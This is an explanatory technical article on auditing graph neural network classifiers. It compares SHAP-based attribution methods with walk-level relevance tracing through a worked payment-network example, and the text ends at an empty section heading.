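# SHAP and path-level explanations for auditing graph-based classifiers

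## Graph classifiers, audits and two kinds of explanation

A graph-based classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns a class to a member of a network, a pair of members or a whole network, using both the members' own properties and their connections. *GNN Explainers 2.0*, a 2026 conference tutorial by Khan, Ke and colleagues, lists fraud detection among the common uses, along with recommendation and question answering. Suppose a payment company runs such a model and freezes an account that the model flags. An auditor who reviews the case must find out what the model relied on. The reason could lie in the account's own record, in the records of accounts that paid it, or in the way those accounts connect to it. The model outputs a single score, which does not show which of these mattered.

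Researchers have developed two kinds of explanation for such cases. The first gives each input a score. SHAP, a well-known family of methods of this kind, computes these scores as Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing up a joint result. The second, path-level explanation, identifies the routes through the network that carried the evidence.

### Graphs and message passing

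A graph consists of nodes and the edges between them. In a payment network, each account is a node, and an edge from one account to another means that the first paid the second. Nodes have features, which are numbers that describe them, such as an account's age or its number of fraud reports. Edges can have features too. In a typed graph, nodes or edges also fall into categories. For example, card payments and bank transfers are edges of different types, and a model can apply different rules to each.

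The flagged account is an example of node classification, in which the model labels single nodes. In link prediction, the model predicts whether an edge exists between two nodes. The tutorial slides of Khan and colleagues give the example of a missing link between a drug and a disease. Graph classification assigns one label to an entire graph, such as "mutagenic" to a molecule whose atoms are the nodes.

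For all these tasks the usual model is a graph neural network (GNN), which Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, calls the default for relational data. A GNN works by message passing. Every node starts with a state, a list of numbers that holds its features. In each layer of the network, every node collects messages from its neighbours, adds them up and uses the sum to update its state. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) gives a general form that covers at least eight earlier models:

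$$m_v^{(l)} = \sum_{u \in N(v)} M_l\left(h_v^{(l-1)},\, h_u^{(l-1)},\, e_{uv}\right), \qquad h_v^{(l)} = U_l\left(h_v^{(l-1)},\, m_v^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the state of node $v$ after layer $l$, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $e_{uv}$ holds the features of the edge between $u$ and $v$, including its type. All nodes share the message function $M_l$ and the update function $U_l$, which are learned in training. For graph classification, a readout function combines the final states of all nodes. The paper gives the formula for undirected graphs and notes that extending it to directed graphs is trivial. In a directed payment network, $N(v)$ would contain only the accounts that pay $v$.

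The formula limits which nodes can affect a score. Suppose accounts F and G pay a hub H, H pays A and B, and both A and B pay T, the account under review. After one layer, T's state depends on A and B. After two layers it also depends on H, because the states that A and B send in the second layer already contain H's message from the first. After three layers it also depends on F and G. In general, a network of L layers draws on nodes at most L steps ("hops") away, so a two-layer GNN would give T the same score whatever F and G had done. Auditors can rarely be this certain, but the certainty is lost if someone computed an account's features from the wider graph before training, because those features bring in information from beyond the limit.

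### Built-in and post-hoc explanations

A post-hoc explanation is computed for a trained model without changing the model, while a built-in explanation is part of the model's own computation.

An additive model shows the appeal of the built-in kind. Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions*, present AMIGA, a classifier that gives a graph the score

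$$s(G) = \beta_0 + \sum_{v} \left( F(x_v) + S(c_v) + A(x_v)\,B(c_v) \right)$$

The term $F$ depends only on a node's features $x_v$. The term $S$ depends only on $c_v$, which counts how often the node takes part in small recurring patterns such as triangles. The product $AB$ represents the joint effect of features and patterns. The terms add up exactly to the model's score.

Explanations that add up exactly can still be misread. In GNAN, an earlier additive model, a node's relevance score is a weighted sum of contributions from every node in the graph. If node u contributes 1, its neighbour v contributes nothing, and the weight between them is 0.5, then v still has a relevance of 0.5, and an auditor would wrongly suspect it. AMIGA avoids this by keeping each node's terms separate, but Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues warn that its pattern scores describe the computation and don't predict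 what would happen if someone deleted the pattern. AMIGA was more accurate than GNAN on eight of ten benchmarks, but less accurate than ordinary GNNs on most of the real-world ones.

An auditor usually has to work with the model as built, which leaves only post-hoc methods. According to *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026), most GNN explainers are post-hoc and also local, meaning that they explain one prediction at a time. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over many inputs. The study describes global explanation as the harder problem and gives the example of XGNN, which generates graph patterns that lead the model to predict a given class.

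### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can misrepresent a model and still be convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model arrived at its output. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real grounds. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation, because legal consequences depend on it. The auditor of a frozen account is in much the same position.

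Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because a person who could tell would already understand the model. They add that better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because they would trust the cases where the highlighting looked better, but the highlighting would have no relation to how the model works.

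Built-in explanations need the same scrutiny, even when a model is called "inherently interpretable". *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly they can fail in GNNs where an extractor selects a piece of the graph as the explanation and a classifier receives only that piece. The classifier cannot use anything outside the explanation, but the extractor can use the whole graph to work out the label and then pass it on in code. Suppose the graphs contain red and blue nodes, the right label is "positive" when blue outnumbers red, and every graph also contains one green and one violet node. The extractor can count the colours itself, then pass on the violet node for "positive" and the green node for "negative". The classifier reaches perfect accuracy by decoding this signal, but the stated explanation is a node that occurs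 in every graph and so cannot distinguish the classes.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that five published architectures can reach the best possible accuracy with explanations of this sort. They also deliberately trained three architectures on four datasets to give irrelevant explanations. In eleven of the twelve combinations, the output matched the planted explanation with an F1 score (a measure of overlap) of at least 92 percent, and accuracy barely fell. On a molecule dataset, one model went from 80.6 to 79.6 percent. Such an attack requires control over training, which a model's provider has. Some models developed the same behaviour under normal training, which is more troubling for honest providers. Others did not, including one that correctly picked out the digit in images of handwritten numbers.

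Faithfulness is hard to measure. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) found in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* that an explanation can do well on one faithfulness metric and badly on another. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that strictly faithful explanations exist and argue for measuring the degree of faithfulness for a particular model or range of inputs. Some audits already check one explanation against another. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) compares the reasons language models give for their own credit-risk predictions with SHAP scores. Because this comparison uses SHAP as the standard, it also needs evidence that SHAP is faithful.

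### What an auditor needs to know

The auditor of the frozen account wants to know whether the model uses a forbidden attribute, what route the evidence takes, what would change the decision, and whether the pattern holds across cases.

*Finding Counterfactual Evidences for Node Classification* (2025) reports predictions that depended on forbidden attributes. GNNExplainer identified race as a critical feature in the Bail dataset and gender in the German dataset. When the researchers altered these features, the prediction changed for 2,947 test cases in Bail and 61 in German. The model rated one male customer "good", which would have qualified him for a loan, but rated him "bad" when the researchers changed his recorded gender. Deleting such an attribute from the scored person's record is not enough on a graph, because message passing still brings in the neighbours' attributes.

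The same paper objects to this kind of test because a person can seldom change their gender and the altered customer does not exist in the data. Its own method looks for existing nodes to use for the comparison. The objection is sound when the explanation is meant to tell customers what they could do differently. It matters less for an auditor, who alters the record to test the model. However, a record unlike anything in the training data may produce a strange output for reasons unrelated to discrimination. Explaining what would change a decision also differs from explaining what supports it. Khan and colleagues call an explanation factual if it identifies a part of the graph that preserves the output, and counterfactual if removing the part flips the prediction.

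Routes have a direction. H paying A is different from A paying H, and the difference may decide a money laundering case. Yet most existing explainers overlook the direction of edges, according to *Ignoring Directionality Leads to Compromised Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2025).

One flipped loan decision could be a fluke, but 2,947 flipped predictions are a pattern. To find patterns, an auditor can collect local explanations case by case or use a global method. *GRAFT* (2026) falls between the two. It computes feature scores for representative nodes of each class and combines them into a ranking of the features that drive predictions of that class.

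### What "path" means

A path in the data is a chain of payments that visits no account twice, such as F→H→A→T. Inside the network, evidence moves along a walk, a sequence of nodes with one step for each layer. Walks and paths often coincide, but most GNNs let a node keep its old state, which counts as a step from the node to itself. The two-step path H→A→T therefore corresponds to three walks in a three-layer network, because H's signal can pause at H, A or T.

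A decision tree, which classifies by a series of tests, also has paths, but these are branches from the first test to the final answer, unrelated to routes through a graph. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) use "path" in another sense in *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, to mean a straight line of artificial inputs between a baseline and the real input. Path-level explanation concerns only routes in the data and walks through the layers.

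### Two models of one payment network

The six accounts can show why routes matter even when nobody disputes the inputs. Let F have a fraud report on record and G a chargeback, a card payment that the bank reversed. Each account has two features, one for each kind of mark, so F starts in the state (1, 0), G in (0, 1) and all others in (0, 0). H pays A by card and B by bank transfer. Two rival models score T, and they add up the following amounts:

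| Route | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| F→H→A→T | 0.5 | 0 |
| F→H→B→T | 0 | 0.5 |
| G→H→A→T | 0 | 0.5 |
| G→H→B→T | 0.5 | 0 |

Both are linear GNNs with three layers, which means that they only multiply by fixed weights and add. To keep the example small, a node's new state is just the sum of its incoming messages:

$$h_v^{(l)} = \sum_{u \to v} W^{(l)}_{r(u,v)}\, h_u^{(l-1)}$$

where $r(u,v)$ is the type of the edge from $u$ to $v$ and $W$ is the weight matrix for that type and layer.

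The first layer copies states along the edges. H receives (1, 0) from F and (0, 1) from G, so it holds (1, 1), with F's signal in the first coordinate and G's in the second. The models differ only in the second layer. In Model 1, the weights for card payments pass on the first coordinate and the weights for bank transfers pass on the second, so A holds (1, 0) and B holds (0, 1). Model 2 swaps these weights, so A holds G's signal and B holds F's. The third layer copies states again, so T holds (1, 1) in both models. The final score is half the sum of T's two coordinates, so both models give T a score of 1.

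They would also agree for any other features, as long as all the payments stay in place, because both coordinates of H reach T in both models. Now suppose the payment from H to A turns out to be a booking error. Model 1 loses the evidence about F and Model 2 loses the evidence about G, but both scores fall to 0.5. The scores differ only if the company also withdraws the fraud report against F. Model 1 then still gives 0.5, because G's chargeback arrives through B, and Model 2 gives 0.

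## How SHAP assigns credit in a graph

Both payment models give account T a score of 1. SHAP divides this score among the inputs using the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for games in which players earn a joint payout.

### The Shapley formula

Let $N$ be a set of $n$ players, and let $v(S)$ be the payout that a group $S$ of them, called a coalition, would achieve without the others. In SHAP the players are inputs, and $v(S)$ is the model's score when only the inputs in $S$ are present. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

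$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\left[\,v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\,\right]$$

The bracket is the marginal contribution of $i$, the change in payout when $i$ joins $S$. The fraction is the share of the players' possible arrival orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The formula therefore averages the marginal contribution of $i$ over all arrival orders.

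In the payment network, the two players are F's fraud report and G's chargeback. T scores 0 with neither, 0.5 with either one alone and 1 with both. Each raises the score by 0.5 whether it is added first or second, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5 in both Model 1 and Model 2.

The order in which features are added matters when their effects do not simply add up. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, uses the example of a sickness score that is 5 for a fever alone or a cough alone, 2 for both together and 0 for neither. Whichever symptom is added first raises the score by 5, and the other then lowers it by 3, so each symptom gets an average credit of 1. Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide the credit in this example and one other, and the answers agreed with SHAP much better than with two rival methods. This supports the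 claim that the division rule is intuitive, but it does not test SHAP on a complex model, because the participants knew how the score worked.

The Shapley value is the only rule for assigning credit that satisfies all four of the following axioms. Efficiency means that the values add up to the difference between the payout with all players and the payout with none. Symmetry means that two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same value. The dummy axiom means that a player who never changes the payout gets 0. Linearity means that if a game is the sum of two games, each player's value is the sum of that player's values in the two.

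Lundberg and Lee arrive at the same formula from three properties. Local accuracy requires the values, plus a base value for the case where no input is present, to add up to the model's output. Missingness gives an absent input no credit. Consistency means that if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every situation, its value must not fall. Their theorem applies to any explanation of the form

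$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if input $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. Several older methods have this form, among them LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one prediction. Lundberg and Lee conclude that any method of this form whose values differ from the Shapley values must break local accuracy or consistency.

### KernelSHAP

The formula needs the model's score for every coalition, and $n$ players form $2^n$ coalitions. The six payments in the example form 64, but thirty payments would form more than a billion. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, estimates all the values together from a sample of coalitions:

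1. Draw a sample of coalitions and write each one as a row of ones (present) and zeros (absent).
2. For each row, build an input in which the present players keep their real values and baseline values replace the absent ones.
3. Run the model on each of these inputs and record the score.
4. Fit the linear function $g$ to the scores by weighted least squares. Its coefficients $\phi_i$ are the estimated Shapley values.

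The weight of a coalition in step 4 depends only on its size:

$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

With four players, a coalition of one or three has a weight of 1/4 and a coalition of two has a weight of 1/8. Very small and very large coalitions get the most weight because they show a single player's effect most directly. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, so in practice $g$ must match the model exactly for both.

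Lundberg and Lee prove that with these weights, a regression over all coalitions returns the exact Shapley values. The computation this requires grows as $2^n + n^3$. Using only a sample of coalitions gives an estimate, whose quality depends on which coalitions are in the sample. Graph methods differ a good deal in which coalitions they sample.

### The choice of baseline

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the analyst has to choose what replaces it in step 2. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the average score over cases that share the present inputs' values. Because this average is hard to compute, they offer two shortcuts. Analysts who assume the inputs are independent can draw the absent values from the data without regard to the present ones. If they also assume the model is linear, they can replace each absent value with that input's mean.

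Different choices of the value function $v$ define different games, which can have different Shapley values. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) argues that this makes the uniqueness theorem meaningless. The theorem gives one answer for each $v$ but doesn't show which $v$ to choose.

In one example, a model takes two features, $x$ and $y$, and computes $y^2$. In nearly all the data $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 1 or 2, but the case being explained is a rare one with $x = 5$ and $y = 5$. Neither value occurs in any other case, so knowing either feature is enough to predict a score of 25, compared with an average of about 2.5. Conditional averages therefore divide the 22.5 difference equally, giving $x$ and $y$ 11.25 each, although the output does not depend on $x$. Sundararajan and Najmi saw the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression. The model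 ignored seven of its ten features, but the conditional method gave those seven non-zero credit. With a single fixed baseline, they got exactly 0.

The conditional version of SHAP is useful for studying the data because it spreads credit over features that carry the same information. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows this for correlated features in linear models, but finds the result unnatural when the model doesn't use one of the features. An auditor checking whether a model uses a forbidden attribute needs a version that gives no credit to unused inputs.

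The terminology makes it easy to confuse these versions. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) distinguishes conditional, interventional and baseline Shapley values. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists random, conditional and interventional ways to fill in absent features, and uses "interventional" for replacements that follow a causal model of the data. The term "SHAP values" alone doesn't identify which version an analyst computed.

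A fixed baseline is simpler, but the analyst still has to choose one. All zeros is a common choice, and it produced the 0.5 for each mark above. If the analyst uses the network's mean instead, an absent mark becomes 1/6, because one account in six has a fraud report and one in six has a chargeback. T then has a base score of 1/6 with both marks absent, and each mark gets 5/12. The zero baseline compares T with an account that has no bad history upstream, while the mean baseline compares it with an account whose upstream history is average. For each baseline, the two models give the same figures.

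### Features and nodes as players

On a graph, the analyst must also decide what the players are. *GraphSVX* (Duval and Malliaros, 2021) treats the explained node's own features and all the other nodes as players in one calculation. It replaces an absent feature with that feature's mean in the dataset and removes an absent node's connections, so that no information can reach the explained node from or through the absent one. It then gives each feature and each node a signed score.

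Isolating absent nodes gives credit to intermediaries. In Model 1, F's evidence reaches T only if F, H and A are all present, and G's evidence only if G, H and B are. Each complete trio adds 0.5, which is credited to whichever member is added last. Each member is the last of its trio in a third of all orders, so its average credit from that trio is a third of 0.5, or 1/6. H belongs to both trios and gets 1/3, while F, G, A and B get 1/6 each. In Model 2 the trios are F, H, B and G, H, A, which give the same five values.

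The result changes if an absent node keeps its connections and only its features are set to zero. H, A and B have no marks, so they get 0, and F and G get 0.5 each. Both divisions are valid, but isolating a node credits the account for the evidence it holds and the evidence it passes on, while zeroing its features credits it only for the evidence it holds.

Isolation can also hide the influence of distant nodes. If F is the only node in a coalition, it has no connection to T, so the coalition shows no influence from F. Duval and Malliaros try to correct this by restoring one shortest path between a distant node and the explained one. But in the payment network, two shortest paths join F to T, and in Model 1 only the one through A carries F's evidence. F's score would therefore depend on which path the algorithm happened to restore.

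The number of coalitions doubles with each added feature or node, so GraphSVX samples them. It draws mainly very small and very large coalitions, up to a maximum size set by the user.

### Edges as players

*GNNShap* (Akkas and Azad, 2024) treats each edge as a player. To represent an edge as absent, it deletes the edge, so no message passes along it. Each edge receives a signed score, and a positive score means the edge raises the predicted probability of the class.

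In the payment example, Model 1 adds F's 0.5 only when F→H, H→A and A→T are all present, and G's 0.5 only when G→H, H→B and B→T are. SHAP divides each 0.5 equally among its three edges, and no edge belongs to both groups, so all six edges get 1/6. Model 2 groups the edges differently, but each edge still belongs to exactly one group of three, so all six again get 1/6.

Real networks have far more edges, and GNNShap reduces the work in several ways. It first discards edges that cannot affect the prediction because their messages would reach the target node only after the last layer. Earlier methods kept them because they included every edge among the nodes within reach of the target. On Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, discarding these edges cut the number of players by 78 on average for a two-layer GNN. GNNShap also skips the model run for any coalition in which no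 edge enters the target node, because the prediction must be the same as for the empty coalition. This saved about a fifth of the runs.

The sampling differs from GraphSVX too. GNNShap draws coalitions of every size and sets the number for each size in proportion to

$$\rho_{|S|} = \frac{n-1}{|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

which is the KernelSHAP weight of all coalitions of that size together. Small and large coalitions still dominate, but medium ones are no longer missing. GNNShap generates the coalitions in parallel on a graphics processor, joins many of the reduced graphs into one large graph of separate pieces so that the model can process them together, and then solves the weighted regression.

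Akkas and Azad tested GNNShap on two-layer GNNs and six datasets, explaining 100 nodes in each. On Cora, GNNShap took 6.7 seconds for all 100 nodes with 10,000 samples per node. GraphSVX took 908 seconds, and GNNExplainer, which learns a mask over edges and features, took 96 seconds. To measure accuracy, they deleted the ten edges with the highest scores and recorded how much the predicted probability changed. The average change on Cora was 0.206 for GNNShap, 0.178 for GraphSVX and 0.032 for GNNExplainer. GNNShap led on five of the six datasets, and GraphSVX was slightly ahead on the other.

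Akkas and Azad also ran GraphSVX's sampling scheme in their own software, which helps separate the effect of the software from that of the sampling. It took 24 seconds on Cora, so most of the gain in speed came from the software. The change in sampling hardly affected the search for important edges (0.206 against 0.200), but it mattered for unimportant ones. When they deleted the 30 percent of edges with the lowest scores, the prediction moved by 0.009 with GNNShap's sampling and by 0.062 with GraphSVX's. Medium-sized coalitions seem to reveal which edges have no effect on the prediction.

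The scores are estimates. Akkas and Azad acknowledge that their sampling does not guarantee how close the scores are to the true Shapley values, and deletion tests do not measure that distance.

### Motifs as players

A single edge may mean little to a domain expert. *Explaining Identity-aware Graph Classifiers through the Language of Motifs* (Perotti, Bajardi and colleagues, 2022) presents GRAPHSHAP, which scores larger units chosen by the user. These units are motifs, small connected patterns of edges among particular nodes. The user can supply motifs as hypotheses or extract them from a dataset. GRAPHSHAP applies to whole-graph classifiers where each node stands for the same thing in every graph, such as a region of the brain.

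GRAPHSHAP gives each motif a signed score and has two ways of treating a motif as absent. "Remove" deletes every edge that belongs to the absent motif. "Toggle" deletes the motif's edges where they exist and adds them where they don't, so a missing connection can also get credit. In a test with planted motifs, toggle scores matched the expected ranking better than remove scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

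Perotti and colleagues applied the method to a classifier that predicted autism from the brain networks of 871 people. For one patient, the autism prediction depended almost entirely on the absence of one of the ten motifs they had extracted from the data. A method that scores only existing edges could not have detected this dependence. The finding is about the classifier rather than autism, and the classifier was right only 68.5 percent of the time.

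An exact calculation needs $2^n$ masked graphs for $n$ motifs. The researchers therefore tried a shortcut that uses only the outermost coalitions, with two marginal contributions per motif. This made it practical to score 100 motifs, and on the brain data the shortcut's scores had a median correlation of 0.997 with the exact ones. A high correlation preserves the ranking but not necessarily the size of the scores. Anyone who reimplements GRAPHSHAP should also check the weights, because those in the published formula differ from the Shapley weights and would halve the score when there is only one motif.

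Overlapping motifs are a more serious difficulty. Suppose an auditor makes the four payment routes the players and uses the "remove" rule. In Model 1, F→H→B→T carries no evidence, but masking it lowers T's score to 0 because it deletes F→H, which F's evidence depends on, and H→B and B→T, which G's evidence depends on. Masking F→H→A→T, which does carry evidence, leaves G's route intact and a score of 0.5. The Shapley values are 1/3 for each of the two routes that carry no evidence and 1/6 for each of the two that do. These values do differ between the models in this case, but an auditor who assumed that the routes with the highest values carried the evidence would choose the wrong pair in both.

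### Subgraphs as players

*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduces SubgraphX, which searches for the players itself. The method treats a connected subgraph as one player and each nearby node outside it as a separate player. It computes the subgraph's Shapley value, then compares it with those of other subgraphs.

The search starts from the whole graph and removes nodes one at a time until the remaining piece is small enough. Monte Carlo tree search guides the removals, exploring neglected options early on and later concentrating on those that have led to high scores. An absent node keeps its edges but has all its features set to zero, because GNNs can react strongly to changes in a graph's structure. In the payment network, F, H and G together therefore have a value of 1 in both models. H is included only because the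 piece must be connected. A and B add nothing to the piece's value.

SubgraphX outputs a single connected subgraph, which is easy to read, but it doesn't rank the subgraph's parts. The search is also slow because every candidate subgraph needs its own Shapley estimate. To save time, Yuan and colleagues sample 100 coalitions for each estimate and, for a network with L layers, consider only nodes within L steps of the candidate. With these shortcuts, SubgraphX took 77.8 seconds per graph on molecules of about 25 atoms, compared with 16.2 for GNNExplainer. Sampling from all nodes took 865 seconds, and evaluating every coalition took more than ten hours. When Akkas and Azad tried SubgraphX on 15 nodes of Cora, each with fewer than 50 edges to consider, it ran for over 6,000 seconds, and they left it out of their comparison.

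### Exact interactions with GraphSHAP-IQ

A Shapley value combines a player's individual effect with its share of joint effects, which can hide the size of each. In the sickness score, fever alone adds 5, but its Shapley value is 1. The difference comes from the interaction between fever and cough, the part of their joint effect that their separate effects do not account for. Each symptom adds 5 alone and together they add 2, so the interaction is 2 − 5 − 5 = −8. Half of this goes to each symptom, which gives fever a value of 5 − 4 = 1.

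The general formula for the interaction within a group $S$ is

$$m(S) = \sum_{R \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|R|}\, v(R)$$

These quantities, called Möbius interactions, add up to the full score, and the Shapley value divides each one equally among its members. When absent players are represented as isolated nodes, Model 1 has an interaction of 0.5 among F, H and A and another among G, H and B. Model 2 has interactions of 0.5 among F, H and B and among G, H and A. All other interactions are zero in both models.

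Computing every interaction in a graph with $n$ nodes normally takes $2^n$ model runs. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) presents GraphSHAP-IQ, which avoids most of these runs. Despite the similar name, it is unrelated to GRAPHSHAP. The players are nodes, and an absent node keeps its edges but has its features replaced by the graph's average features. GraphSHAP-IQ gives a signed score to each node and, if the user wants them, to pairs and larger groups.

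GraphSHAP-IQ relies on the limited reach of message passing. In a network with k layers, a node's final state depends only on the nodes within k steps of it, which form its neighbourhood. If the model then adds or averages the final states of all nodes and applies a linear output layer, the graph's score is a weighted sum of those states. A group of nodes can therefore interact in the score only if the whole group lies within some node's neighbourhood. GraphSHAP-IQ runs the model only for those groups and sets all other interactions to zero, with no loss of accuracy.

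In a chain of 30 nodes, a one-layer GNN gives each node a neighbourhood of at most three nodes. Only 116 groups of nodes, counting the empty one, fit inside at least one neighbourhood, whereas the full calculation would need more than a billion runs of the model. Real graphs are less regular, but the savings can still be large. For one molecule with 30 atoms, Muschalik and colleagues needed 7,693 runs. Among the exact interactions for a benzene molecule, the largest positive one belonged to the six carbon atoms of the ring, the structure the model had learned to recognise.

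If the largest neighbourhood contains $k$ nodes, the number of runs can reach $n \cdot 2^k$, so the method scales well with the size of a graph but badly with its density and with the number of layers. Muschalik and colleagues did not attempt the exact count of runs when a neighbourhood had more than 23 nodes. A neighbourhood of 23 nodes already has over 8 million groups, and a payment hub with 40 direct partners exceeds that size after one layer. In the small example, all the accounts lie within three steps of T, so the method would save no runs there.

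For such cases, GraphSHAP-IQ has an approximate version that ignores interactions above a chosen size. The other condition is that the model's output stage is linear. When the researchers replaced the linear output with a small neural network, interactions appeared between atoms that no single neighbourhood contained, and the shortcut was no longer exact. The two versions of the model had similar accuracy, so an auditor has to check the architecture.

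### Exact attribution by design

Another approach is to build the model so that its attributions are easy to compute. APEX, the framework that Feng and colleagues proposed in 2026, uses the Aumann–Shapley value, a relative of the Shapley value for inputs that can change gradually. Shapley's players are either present or absent. In the Aumann–Shapley version all inputs rise together in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to their real values $x$, and each input collects credit for its effect along the way:

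$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\left(x' + \tau\,(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\, d\tau$$

The players are single feature values, and the scores of a node's features add up to a score for the node. Both payment models are linear, so F and G again get 0.5 each from a baseline of zero. In nonlinear models, Aumann–Shapley values can differ from the Shapley values SHAP uses. For $f = x_1 x_2^2$ with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero, the Shapley value gives each input 1/2, while the Aumann–Shapley value gives 1/3 to $x_1$ and 2/3 to $x_2$.

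For an ordinary GNN, the integral has no convenient formula. The usual method, Integrated Gradients, approximates it by sampling points along the line, which leaves an error if there are too few points. Feng and colleagues remove this error with a special architecture, PolyGIN, in which every operation is a polynomial. Its non-linear step turns $z$ into $z + \theta z^2$, where the model learns $\theta$. Each block at most doubles the degree of the polynomial, so $L$ blocks give a degree of at most $2^L$, and the derivative in the integral has a degree of at most $2^L - 1$. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard rule of numerical integration, integrates such a polynomial exactly with $2^{L-1}$ well-chosen points. The four-block network in their experiments needs eight points, and with that many the error fell to the level of rounding.

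With this restriction, PolyGIN's accuracy in tests stayed within one percentage point of a comparable standard GNN's on five datasets and was slightly higher on one of them. But the number of points doubles with each extra block, and repeated squaring can make the values inside a deep network very large.

APEX can explain a model that a company already runs only if that model is a polynomial. Common components such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, and attention weights break its guarantee of exactness. The final step that turns scores into probabilities would break it too, so APEX explains the raw score. The guarantee covers only the integral. The analyst must still choose a baseline, and Feng and colleagues used zero-valued features as theirs when testing explanation quality.

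## How credit is traced along walks through the network

Most SHAP methods run the model many times with different inputs present. Another way to assign credit is to trace a score the model has already computed back through the layers. Recording which node the trace passes through in each layer gives a score for every route, and these scores differ between the two payment models.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

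Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a 2015 method for explaining neural networks. It assigns relevance to neurons, which in a GNN are the individual numbers in a node's state. LRP first gives the output neuron a relevance equal to the model's score. It then divides this relevance among the neurons one layer down, in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats the step until it reaches the input features. If a neuron with a relevance of 2 received 3 from one neighbour and 1 from another, LRP passes 1.5 to the first and 0.5 to the second. In a network without biases (constants that a layer adds regardless of its input), the relevances within each layer add up to the score.

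In Model 1, each of T's two coordinates supplies half the score, so each has a relevance of 0.5. The first coordinate came from A and the second from B, so A and B get 0.5 each. Both amounts then pass to H, where they are split into 0.5 for F and 0.5 for G. Model 2 gives the same figures. LRP adds the relevance arriving at H from A and B, so it loses the information about whether each account's mark travelled through A or B.

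### Scoring a whole walk

GNN-LRP, which Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, introduced, keeps that information. It fixes one node per layer and passes relevance back only along that sequence. For a graph convolutional network (GCN), a simple GNN that sums the neighbours' states, multiplies by a weight matrix and applies ReLU, the rule is

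$$R_{jKL\ldots} = \sum_{k \in K} \frac{\lambda_{JK}\, h_j\, \hat{w}_{jk}}{\sum_{J'} \sum_{j' \in J'} \lambda_{J'K}\, h_{j'}\, \hat{w}_{j'k}}\; R_{kL\ldots}, \qquad \hat{w}_{jk} = w_{jk} + \gamma \max(0, w_{jk})$$

Capital letters are the nodes the walk visits in consecutive layers, and small letters are neurons inside them. $R_{kL\ldots}$ is the relevance traced back to neuron $k$ along the later part of the walk. The numerator measures what neuron $j$ contributed to $k$, using the edge weight $\lambda_{JK}$, the value $h_j$ and the learned weight $w_{jk}$. The denominator sums these contributions over all neurons in all neighbours. The parameter $\gamma \geq 0$ sets how much extra weight positive contributions get. The walk's score is the total relevance of the starting node's neurons.

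For F→H→A→T in Model 1, the calculation runs as follows:

1. T's two coordinates have a relevance of 0.5 each.
2. A supplied all of T's first coordinate and none of the second, so A's first coordinate gets 0.5.
3. A's first coordinate came from H's first coordinate, which gets the 0.5.
4. H's first coordinate came entirely from F, so the walk scores 0.5.

In Model 1, the trace for G→H→A→T is the same until the last step. G contributed nothing to H's first coordinate, so that walk scores 0. F→H→A→T and G→H→B→T get 0.5 each, and the other two walks get 0. In Model 2, card payments carry the second coordinate, so the relevance that comes back through A goes to G, and F→H→B→T and G→H→A→T get 0.5 each.

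These scores are exact because both networks are linear. Multiplying out the three layers turns T's score into a sum with one term for each walk:

$$s_T = \sum_{u \to v \to w \to T} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}^{\top}\, W^{(3)}_{r(w,T)}\, W^{(2)}_{r(v,w)}\, W^{(1)}_{r(u,v)}\, h^{(0)}_u$$

With $\gamma = 0$, the denominators in the GNN-LRP rule cancel from layer to layer and leave exactly these terms. The payment models have no negative weights, so any other $\gamma$ gives the same result. Deleting a payment lowers T's score by the total score of the walks that used it.

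### What gamma changes in a nonlinear network

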